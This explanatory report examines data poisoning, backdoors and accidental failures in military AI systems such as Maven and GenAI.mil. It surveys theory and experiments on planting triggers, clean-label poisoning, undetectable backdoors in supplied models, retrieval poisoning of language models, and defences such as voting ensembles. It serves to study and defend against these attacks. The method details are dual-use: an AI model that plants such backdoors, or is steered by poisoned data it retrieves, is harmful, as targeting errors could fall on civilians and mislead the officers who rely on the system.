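# Data poisoning and accidents as risks to algorithms used in national security

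## The systems, their data and the ways they fail

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use algorithms that learn from data to recognise objects in pictures, sort intelligence, propose targets and defend computer networks. The trained part of such a system, called a model, is a program that turns an input, such as an image or question, into an output, such as a label or answer. The model learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the behaviour, and a fault in the examples can later appear in the model's behaviour.

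Data poisoning exploits this dependence. An attacker adds or changes data so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. An accident is a harmful failure that nobody intended, whether caused by data, software, design or use. The two can look alike. When a system labels a bus as a missile launcher, the people reading the label have no immediate way to know whether the system learned from sabotaged pictures or from too few pictures of buses.

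### What the algorithms do

The Maven Smart System is among the best documented of the military systems now in wide use. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to military intelligence. The data company Palantir now builds the system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a platform that puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto a single map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly.

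Several kinds of algorithm process this material. Vision models, often trained on specialised images, pick out possible targets in live video and draw a yellow box around each. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike a chosen target, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, answer analysts' questions in ordinary English and search for patterns across thousands of detections. Defense One (2026) reports that Maven also assesses the damage after a strike.

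Maven is a decision-support system, software that gathers information and recommends options while formally leaving the decision to a person. Analysts check the labels and a user orders the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. However, Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, which draws on conversations with Palantir staff in May 2026, describes a setting in which a person approves the target and the software makes the whole connection from sensor to weapon.

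The pace of targeting also matters. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. CSIS cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. A smaller staff presumably also means fewer people who might notice that something is wrong. Critics worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Nilza Amaral of the London institute Chatham House, who fears that human approval could become a formality.

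The number of people exposed to such errors is growing quickly. According to Harper, Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October.

GenAI.mil is a much more ordinary tool with far more users. It is a Pentagon web portal to commercial language models, described in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and was meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok joined it on 31 August 2026. A dispute over contract terms kept out Anthropic's Claude, which had until then supplied the language functions in Maven. The portal handles sensitive but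 unclassified material, and the Pentagon expects people to use ChatGPT there for planning, policy, logistics and administration. More than 2 million people used the portal in a single week, according to a defence official cited in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

A mistake in a logistics summary is less dramatic than one in a target list, but people are also less likely to double-check it.

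### How a model learns

Suppose an air force wants a model that tells fighter jets from airliners. People first collect thousands of photographs and attach the right label to each. The model starts as a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters; Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, puts the range at anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions. Software passes a photograph through the function, compares the output with the label, scores the error and shifts the parameters slightly so that the error shrinks. It then does the same with the next photograph, and goes through the whole collection many times. In symbols, training searches for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average error

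$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

as small as possible, where $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the model's output and $\ell$ the error score.

That expression contains nothing about what a jet is. If every fighter in the collection stood on desert sand, the model could lower its error about as well by detecting sand as by detecting wings. Marcus Comiter argues in the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the dataset is the model's only source of knowledge and that the patterns it learns are brittle, so a model may fail on data only slightly different from its examples.

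Engineers then test the model on photographs they held back from training. If it does well, they usually freeze its parameters and build it into a larger system, though some systems keep learning in service. The test can miss problems because the held-back photographs normally come from the same collection as the training photographs and share its gaps. It is even less reliable at detecting a backdoor, a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen signal, called the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger might be a mark or a phrase, and a test set that lacks it cannot reveal the backdoor. Hershkovitz (2026) warns in *Data Poisoning Primer* that a poisoned model can therefore pass every routine check and enter service.

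Language models learn by much the same arithmetic. In the first stage, pre-training, the "label" for a stretch of text is the word that comes next, so developers can use huge numbers of web pages and books without paying anyone to annotate them. They then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of sample questions and answers, and adjust it again using people's ratings of its replies. The pre-training data is too large for anyone to read in full. Hershkovitz points out that the datasets used in the later stages are narrower and therefore easier to influence.

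### From the open web to a classified network

Few developers start from scratch. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) describes how much they borrow. For images, the usual starting point was ImageNet, a public collection of over 14 million hand-labelled pictures in more than 20,000 categories. Free collections of overhead imagery also exist. Many developers instead download a pre-trained model, which someone else has trained on a general task, and retrain it slightly for their own. The training code also comes from public libraries. One, TensorFlow, had 2.5 million lines of code and about 4 million downloads a month in early 2021.

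A classified image recogniser might therefore be built as follows. A university publishes a collection of photographs. A company trains a general vision model on it and puts the model online. A defence contractor downloads the model and retrains it on the military's own drone and satellite pictures, in which staff or subcontractors have drawn boxes round the vehicles and named them. For Maven, humans labelled at least 4 million images, according to the encyclopaedia article *Project Maven*, a second-hand source. The finished model goes onto a secure network, where it receives live sensor feeds.

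Someone could tamper with the data or the model at each step. Lohn imagines a junior data collector, paid by a foreign intelligence service, who renames a picture of a fighter jet "passenger jet". Someone who publishes a pre-trained model can withhold the training data or supply a clean set that was not the one used. The remedy in principle is provenance, a record of where data or a model came from and who has changed it, but Lohn thought it virtually impossible for a developer to find out who had shaped every component.

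Secrecy offers only limited protection against poisoned training data. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told the conference Harper covered that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. That rule keeps the data from leaking, but it does not affect what a model learned before it moved onto the secure network, and the language models in Maven came from a commercial developer. Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* reported a similarly limited promise that data in the military ChatGPT stay inside government and do not train OpenAI's public models. This closes one route by which military users' text could reach other people's models, but the military ChatGPT has already learned from public text.

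Outside material can also enter while a system is running. According to Defense One, Maven identifies potential targets by cross-referencing open sources with closed ones such as Defense Intelligence Agency databases. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Nextgov, 2026) quotes a defence official as saying that Gemini on GenAI.mil was good for "search functionality or scraping certain sources". A model used in this way combines what it learned in training with what it looks up.

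### Four kinds of failure

Most of these failures can be classified by whether someone intended them and whether the fault came in through the model's training data or through data it processed in use.

| | Fault in the training data | Fault in data met in use |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | **Data poisoning**: an attacker relabels fighter jets as airliners, or plants a backdoor | **Evasion attack**: an attacker alters the input to a soundly trained model so that it errs. **Retrieval poisoning**: an attacker plants false documents in a store that a model looks things up in while it is being used |
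| Unintended | **Accident**: the examples are mislabelled, out of date or drawn from too narrow a group | **Accident**: conditions differ from those in training, a sensor fails, or the model looks up a record that nobody has updated |

Evasion is the easiest of these to demonstrate. For his 2020 primer, Lohn took a photograph of Healy Hall, a turreted building at Georgetown University, and a common image recogniser classed it as a castle with 85.8 per cent confidence. A program using published techniques then made small changes to the picture that are hard for a human to notice. The same recogniser, with its parameters unchanged, classed the altered picture as a triceratops with 99.9 per cent confidence.

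*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) is the fullest guide to the bottom row and works through invented but plausible scenarios. In one, odd atmospheric conditions over the Bering Strait produce a glare that a missile-defence system mistakes for a series of launches, and the system fires interceptors. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. In another, a skin-cancer app misses tumours in Black patients because its developers trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe. This scenario could go in either column, since one can blame the narrow training data or the wider use. In practice, comparing the two before the system goes into service matters more than deciding which is at fault.

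Stale data, records that were once correct but have not been updated, can also affect either a model's training or the information it uses in operation. Old photographs of an army's vehicles make the training worse, and an old entry in a map or target database makes the answer wrong even when the model works correctly.

Three problems do not fit the table. Automation bias affects the people using the system and can lead them to miss any of the four failures. Arnold and Toner also describe failures of specification, in which a system pursues the goal its designers wrote down but that goal is the wrong one. This can happen even when the data is faultless. Finally, an attacker with access to the model itself can alter its parameters directly, which Hershkovitz calls model poisoning and treats separately from data poisoning.

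### Hard cases

A sticker can be used in evasion or in poisoning, depending on whether the attacker tampered with the model's training. Arnold and Toner cite an experiment in which researchers made advanced vision systems ignore stop signs by putting a few small stickers on the signs. This is evasion, because the stickers exploited weaknesses left by training that nobody had tampered with. Hershkovitz gives an example of poisoning, in which a battlefield recogniser classes any drone carrying a certain sticker as friendly. The sticker works as a trigger because an attacker planted that association during training.

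The two stickers could be physically identical, but retraining the same model on clean data would affect them differently. The planted trigger would stop working, whereas the stickers on the stop sign might well still work, since that model was trained on clean data in the first place. An evasion attacker must find a pattern that the model happens to mishandle, while a poisoner can choose almost any mark in advance but needs access to the training data. An official who mistakes evasion for poisoning may order an audit of the training data, which cannot find the problem.

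An adversary can also cause a language model to give a wrong answer without changing its parameters, by putting an invented report on a website that the model finds while answering an officer's question. Removing the report should correct the answer. Hershkovitz is inconsistent about whether this is data poisoning. His summary includes tampering with "upstream knowledge repositories", but his formal definition limits data poisoning to the training phase. It is better to use the narrower definition and call an attack on the lookup store retrieval poisoning, because the two attacks require different inspections. The same web page can serve both attacks if a model looks it up today and a developer adds it to a training collection next year.

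A lookup store need not be public. The version of Grok on GenAI.mil offers "persistent projects and reusable playbooks", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Such features are useful because they keep material for later, but this also means that a false statement in a shared playbook, whether added maliciously or carelessly, might reach everyone who used it afterwards.

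In some poisoning attacks, every record is accurate. Lohn describes an intruder who wants to get malware past an antivirus program that learns from experience. The intruder first distributes harmless code that resembles the malware. The program correctly learns that this code is safe, and later lets the malware through as well. This is poisoning because the attacker supplied the harmless code to shape what the program learned, even though a check for wrong labels would find none. The example also shows a limit of the table's columns, since a system that keeps learning in service may later train on data it processed in use.

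Intention is an equally unreliable way to tell accidents from attacks. Arnold and Toner imagine an engineer who accidentally releases simulated figures into a live feed of electricity supply, causing a utility's software to shut down several power stations. A saboteur could send the same figures. Arnold and Toner also class as an accident a story in which insurgents paint school buses with patterns designed to make a targeting system mark them as enemy vehicles. By the definitions used here, that is an evasion attack. But the analysts who order the strikes in the heat of the moment don't mean to hit school buses, and from their side it looks very much like an accident.

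### How the concern reached officials

Computer scientists had studied these attacks for years before anyone explained them to governments at length. In 2019 Sven Herpig, at the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, described the points at which an attacker can reach a machine-learning system. In a Belfer Center paper the same year, Comiter took a more alarming tone and proposed that governments make suppliers meet security standards for AI before selling it to the state. Comiter argued that ordinary cybersecurity would not be enough because the weakness lay in how the algorithms learn, which programmers could not patch like a bug.

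Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology then published three short papers within eight months. Lohn's *Hacking AI*, in December 2020, judged that defenders were losing to attackers and that safety would have to come from the larger system, through redundant components and human intervention. His *Poison in the Well*, in June 2021, shifted attention from individual systems to the shared datasets, models and code that many systems use. A month later, Arnold and Toner addressed accidental failures and asked governments to share information about accidents and near misses. Organisations otherwise keep much of this information to themselves or never collect it.

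Lohn's real cases of deliberately corrupted shared resources came from conventional software. In one, the SolarWinds intrusion, Russian hackers got into American companies and agencies through a supplier. His examples of poisoned data and models were demonstrations by researchers. Arnold and Toner invented their scenarios but based most of them on real incidents.

The imbalance has narrowed but not disappeared. Hershkovitz wrote his primer, published in April 2026, for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, with support from Israel's cyber directorate and the defence ministry's research arm. He writes in the summary that data poisoning "is no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but in the body he calls attacks on the training of deployed language models "largely theoretical". Of the four cases he presents as prominent real-world examples, one is a research study of models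 that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Both statements can be defended if the first refers to what researchers have shown to be possible and the second to what adversaries have been caught doing to working systems.

Evidence about poisoning comes mainly from experiments, and evidence about accidents mainly from real events. In one experiment, 250 planted documents were enough to give language models a backdoor. The accidents include the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Preliminary US findings point to outdated maps, and AI's role remains unclear.

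## Theory: how little bad data can change a model

A poisoner leaves the search for the smallest average error alone and changes the examples, so that an honest training run ends with parameters that suit the attacker. Theorists write this as a problem on two levels, one nested inside the other. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, give a formula that, slightly simplified, reads

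$$\max_{P\in\Delta}\; L(V,\theta^{*})\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^{*}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}(D\cup P,\,\theta).$$

The right-hand half describes ordinary training on $D\cup P$, the clean examples $D$ mixed with the poison $P$. Training finds the parameters $\theta^{*}$ that minimize the average training error $\mathcal{L}$. In the left-hand half, the attacker looks for the poison that maximizes $L$, the trained model's error on a separate set of clean examples $V$. $\Delta$ contains everything the attacker can plant, for example up to 50 pictures with false labels.

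An attacker who wants the model to fail only on certain inputs minimises $L(V,\theta^{*})+L(V_t,\theta^{*})$ instead, where $V_t$ contains the target inputs with the attacker's chosen labels. The first term keeps the model accurate on everything else, so that nobody becomes suspicious. If the inputs in $V_t$ all carry a trigger, the result is a backdoor.

Solving the problem takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to retrain the model to find out how each change to $P$ changes $\theta^{*}$. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes shortcuts that estimate the effect without finishing the training. Even so, Cinà and colleagues thought it unclear whether anyone could ruin the general accuracy of a large neural network this way in practice. Researchers still use the formula for simpler models, as *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*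 (2026) does. Backdoors take less computation because an attacker can pick a mark and a false label without optimising anything.

### A worked example

Suppose a sensor gives each vehicle a single reading. Civilian vehicles average 0 and military ones average 10, and the readings within each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The training data contain 100 examples of each class. A simple model computes the two means and draws its dividing line halfway between them, at 5. About 0.6 per cent of military vehicles have readings below 5, and the model misclassifies them as civilian.

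An attacker now adds ten false examples with a reading of 60, all labelled civilian, without changing any genuine records. The civilian mean becomes $(100\times 0+10\times 60)/110\approx 5.45$ and the line moves to $(5.45+10)/2\approx 7.7$. The model then classifies about 13 per cent of military vehicles as civilian.

The mean is vulnerable because it minimises the average *squared* distance to the examples, which gives distant points a great deal of weight. The median, the middle value when the readings stand in order, minimises the plain distance. It hardly notices the same attack:

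| False examples labelled civilian | Line using means | Line using medians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Ten at 60 | 7.73 | 5.13 |
| One at 600 | 7.97 | 5.01 |
| Ten at 4 | 5.18 | 5.13 |
| Sixty at 4 | 5.75 | 5.84 |

Statisticians compare such methods by their breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far off. For $N$ examples, the breakdown point is $1/(N+1)$ for the mean and one half for the median, according to *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017). A single false example can therefore shift the mean by any amount if its value is extreme enough.

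The last two rows of the table show the limits of using the median. It depends on which side of the middle an example falls, not on how far away it is, so ten false examples at 4, an ordinary civilian reading, move it as much as ten at 60. With sixty false examples at 4, the median does slightly worse than the mean.

Such inconspicuous poison does little damage when there is one reading per vehicle, but it does more when each example consists of many numbers, as a picture does. Suppose there are 10,000 genuine civilian pictures of 10,000 pixels each, and every pixel averages 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A typical picture then lies at a distance of $2\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=200$ from the centre of its class. The attacker adds 1,000 false pictures in which every pixel equals 2. This is an unremarkable value for a pixel, and each false picture also lies exactly 200 from the centre, so a filter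 that discards distant examples doesn't catch them. Yet the median of every pixel rises by about 0.25, and together these 10,000 shifts move the civilian centre by $0.25\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=25$. If the military class differs from the genuine civilian class only by 10 in one pixel, nearly every genuine civilian picture now lies closer to the military centre than to the corrupted civilian one, so the model labels it military.

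*All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) describes how outliers close to the bulk of the data can be harmless individually and still do serious damage together. The false pictures in this example all lean in the same direction, and someone who looked along that direction would see them 100 standard deviations out. Better methods exist, and *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) credits two earlier works with the first efficient algorithms that come close to the smallest possible error in many dimensions. These algorithms assume bell-shaped data, but data from real photographs is not bell-shaped. Even for bell-shaped data, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) shows that no method can push the worst-case error below a level proportional to the poisoned share.

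### Room for a backdoor

A backdoor can leave the line where it is. Suppose each vehicle has a second reading $z$, such as the brightness of one corner of the picture, which is always 0 in genuine data. The model computes $x-5-wz$ from the original reading $x$ and classifies the vehicle as military if the result is positive. When $z=0$, the weight $w$ has no effect, so genuine data cannot determine its value. The attacker then adds military vehicles with a bright corner ($z=1$), labelled civilian. A weight of 20 fits both these examples and all the genuine ones. A military vehicle with a reading of 10 and a bright corner now scores $10-5-20=-15$ and is classified as civilian. On clean test pictures, the model gives the same answers as before.

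Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, call this "learning two classifiers in one". They measure a model's spare capacity by counting how many irrelevant sets of inputs it could label in any way without changing its answers on genuine data. Where the count is zero, the kind of backdoor they study is impossible, and they found some natural problems where this is the case. Otherwise, the number of poisoned examples that suffices depends on the model's complexity and the success rate the attacker wants. It does not grow with the amount of clean data, so the poisoned share can be tiny. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar result from experiments on language models, where success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage.

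Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker picks a random direction, which in data with many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to all the genuine examples, and adds one very large example along it. The attacker does not need to see the training data but must know the size of the training set, the range of the inputs and outputs, and the training settings.

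The guarantee is less alarming in practice because the false example it requires can be easy to detect. For a linear classifier trained on 10,000 pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, the formula requires a false example well over a thousand times as large as the largest genuine one, which a simple check on pixel values would reject. Much smaller false examples worked in experiments, but Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether screening would catch them.

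### Guarantees from voting

A developer who cannot keep out all poisoned data can still limit the effect of each poisoned example. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training examples into separate slices, using a fixed rule that depends only on each example's content. For images, the rule uses the sum of the pixel values. They train one model on each slice and let the models vote.

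Suppose there are 50 models, of which 38 answer "civilian" and 12 "military". One added example lands in one slice and can corrupt only the model trained on it. At worst that model switches sides, which narrows the gap of 26 votes by two. After 12 switches the vote is 26 to 24, and the answer stands. A thirteenth makes it 25 to 25. In general, the answer survives

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

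added or removed examples, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the leading answer and its closest rival, the brackets mean rounding down, and $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the rival and 0 otherwise. Here that gives 12, or 13 if ties favour "civilian". Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different slice.

The proof assumes nothing about the attacker's skill or knowledge, but it requires training to be repeatable, so that the same slice always produces the same model. A developer who has only the suspect data can use the same calculation. If those data give 38 votes to 12 and an attacker added no more than 12 examples, clean data would have produced the same answer, though the proof does not guarantee that the answer is correct. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the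 guarantee extends to backdoors as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data.

The drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples. The number was 20 for German traffic signs and nine for CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the tolerable number of poisoned examples is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of examples needed to learn the answer. If that is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

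Such guarantees are hard to get for large language models. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 poisoned documents needs a lead of at least 500 votes, and so at least 500 models, each trained on a five-hundredth of the text and all answering every question. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) reduces this burden somewhat. It examines how robust each voting model is, instead of assuming that one false label always flips its vote, and gets stronger guarantees from fewer slices of the data.

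Voting may also work better than anyone can prove. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that poisoned 10 per cent of the data used to tune a small language model to people's preferences. In one setting the attack succeeded 35.7 per cent of the time against a single model and 1.5 per cent against 20 voting models. That much poison would almost certainly reach all 20 slices, in which case the theorem guarantees no protection.

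### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Voting helps someone who controls the training. A buyer of a finished model is in a weaker position, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to secretly sell tiny changes to applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that turn a refusal into an approval.

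One method uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a component that treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. The bank could test applications for years without finding a valid signature. The method works for any model, and the proof assumes only what digital signatures already require, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. However, the bank may spot the component if it can look inside the model.

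The other method withstands inspection even if the bank examines every weight and every training example. It applies to certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first weights are random numbers that training never changes. The company uses the right data and the right algorithm but tampers with the random numbers, hiding a secret pattern in them while they still look like noise. Adding that pattern to an application flips the answer. An efficient way to tell this model from one without the pattern would also solve mathematical problems that underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The method's weakness is that the same pattern works on every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can copy it.

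Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a supplier can rebuild any network so that further training by the usual method leaves it unchanged. Retraining a downloaded model is therefore not guaranteed to fix it, although a contractor might well notice that the model had learned nothing from the new pictures.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends these results to deeper networks. The networks must first compress their input with a fixed random matrix, and their later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are. Under these conditions, the honest and backdoored models are so alike that no one could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The backdoor lets its owner change an input greatly while barely changing the output.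 The paper also reports that the 2022 method based on random numbers is flawed, because someone without the secret can efficiently find changes that work even better than the secret one.

These proofs all concern a dishonest supplier, and do not show that someone who slips false pictures into a public dataset can hide equally well. The 2022 paper suggested that poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a related limit. To plant a backdoor through false labels, the attacker must teach the model to distinguish inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. If a model can learn that rule from 10,000 labelled examples, a defender with 10,000 examples of the same kind can learn it by repeating the training. Poisoning cannot plant a rule that is too well hidden for a model to learn.

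Kaneko tested this on four language models, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models applied it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy and the defender's recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither side did better than chance. The result mainly helps investigators who already have a representative collection of triggered inputs, and a defender would usually have none before an attack comes to light. The proof also doesn't cover attacks in which the attacker tailors the poisoned inputs, as well as their labels, to the secret.

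A defender may be able to block a backdoor without finding it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who has to judge a single suspicious input. The defender trains new predictors on small random samples of the suspect model's answers, then checks whether most of them give the same answer as the model on that input. A backdoor that is rarely triggered will seldom appear in the samples, so the new predictors tend to give the answer the model would give without the backdoor. This method is efficient for types of model that can be learned efficiently, provided the attacker cannot choose the trigger freely. For programs in general, no efficient defence exists under strong cryptographic assumptions.

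*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors without looking for them. For example, someone may have rigged a calculator to give a wrong answer for 3 + 4. The user can pick a random number $u$, ask for $3+u$ and $4-u$, and have the calculator add the results. The user then repeats this with other values of $u$ and takes the most common answer. This works because the calculator is hardly ever asked for 3 + 4 itself. The same method works for a model if the true answers follow a simple enough pattern, such as a nearly linear one. Nobody has shown that the true answers to "is this a missile launcher?" follow such a pattern.

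### What the theory leaves out

The theorems take the attacker's access, the set $\Delta$ in the two-level formula, as given. They cannot be used to work out how large $\Delta$ is for a foreign intelligence service trying to reach a contractor's labelled drone pictures. Cinà and colleagues note that analysts often assume the attacker has complete knowledge of the data and model, which helps in studying the worst case but is not always realistic. They also doubt that attackers could control a substantial fraction of the training data in many applications. *Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), a report by the research organisation MITRE, discusses the US intelligence community's plans for such systems. It describes poisoning but does not assess the risk, because that depends too heavily on the setting.

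The other omission is ordinary error. Manoj and Blum assume that every clean example has the right label and that some model of the chosen type fits them all perfectly. Under those conditions, a simple model's failure to fit its training data can be a sign of poison. In a real collection, where annotators have mislabelled some of the trucks, the model would fail to fit the data even without poison, so the failure would be weak evidence of an attack. Some results do allow for mistakes. Kaneko's general bound on the number of examples a defender needs rises by a little over half when 10 per cent of the labels are randomly wrong.

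Mistakes also reduce the margin that voting depends on. If poor labels alone turn a vote of 38 to 12 into one of 30 to 20, the result is guaranteed to withstand only four poisoned examples instead of 12. In the worked example, a clerk who entered ten honest readings in the wrong units could place them at 60 and move the line to 7.7, as the attack did.

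## Controlled experiments in poisoning models

Experimenters, like theorists, decide how much access the attacker has. Some let the attacker control the whole training process, while others let the attacker supply only a few correctly labelled pictures. A 90 per cent success rate in one kind of experiment is therefore not directly comparable with the same rate in the other.

### The first backdoors in image recognition

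*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studies an attacker with nearly full control over a model and its training. In its scenario, a customer pays an outside firm to train a model, or downloads a finished one, and tests it only on clean pictures. The firm can change the data, the labels, the training settings and even the parameters.

The first experiment used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The researchers copied some of the training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy and gave it a false label. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. In each case, the attack succeeded on at least 99.9 per cent of marked test images, and the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a test of different amounts of poison, the attack worked when marked images made up only 10 per cent of the training data.

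The second model located American traffic signs in photographs and classified them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. It learned from a collection of 8,612 pictures. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Depending on the sticker, the poisoned models mistook 90 to 94 per cent of marked stop signs for speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean pictures was between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent, against 90.0 for an unpoisoned model. However, the model with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3 per cent of genuine speed-limit signs, down from 88.3, so a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed a problem.

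Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This was a single photograph, but it showed that a trigger planted digitally could work on a physical object.

The last experiment resembles the case of a defence contractor who downloads a model and retrains it. The researchers took a backdoored model trained on American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The new model scored 74.9 per cent on clean signs and 61.6 per cent on signs with the trigger. A model retrained from one without a backdoor fell only from 72.7 to 70.2 per cent, so part of the backdoor had survived. When the researchers multiplied by 20 the weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger, accuracy fell to 45.1 per cent on signs with the trigger and 68.3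 per cent on clean ones. An attacker who can only add pictures to a dataset cannot adjust weights like this.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) poisoned face-recognition models under the assumption that the attacker knows neither the model nor its training data and can add only a small number of examples to that data. In one demonstration, the model identified anyone wearing a particular pair of reading glasses as the person the attacker had chosen, while a different pair had no effect.

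A careful annotator could catch a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, therefore left the labels correct. Suppose the attacker wants the model to mistake one particular photograph of an airplane for a frog. The attacker starts with an ordinary frog picture $x_b$ and looks for a slightly altered version

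$$x_p=\arg\min_x\;\lVert f(x)-f(x_t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-x_b\rVert^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the airplane photograph and $f$ turns a picture into the list of features that the model computes from it. The first term brings the altered frog close to the airplane in the model's features. The second keeps it looking like a frog, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. An annotator correctly labels the result "frog". Training then teaches the model that pictures with these features are frogs, and the airplane has nearly the same features.

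One poisoned picture was enough when a developer retrained only part of an existing model. When the whole network was trained, the attackers needed about 50 and also had to blend a faint image of the target into them. The method needs no trigger, but the attacker must know the model and the exact photograph it will classify. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) tried to remove the need to know the model by surrounding the target's features with those of several poisoned pictures. The aim was for the poisoned pictures to surround the target in a model the attacker had never seen as well.

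### The same attacks under ordinary conditions

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues repeated four well-known attacks under conditions close to those of the original papers, then tested them and two newer attacks on a common benchmark. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. In the two retraining columns, the attacker planted 25 pictures among 2,500. In the last column, the attacker planted 500, and the model was trained from scratch.

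| Attack | Original conditions | Retraining, model known to attacker | Retraining, model unknown | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (the frogs) | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope (surrounding the target) | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
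| Witches' Brew | – | – | – | 26% |

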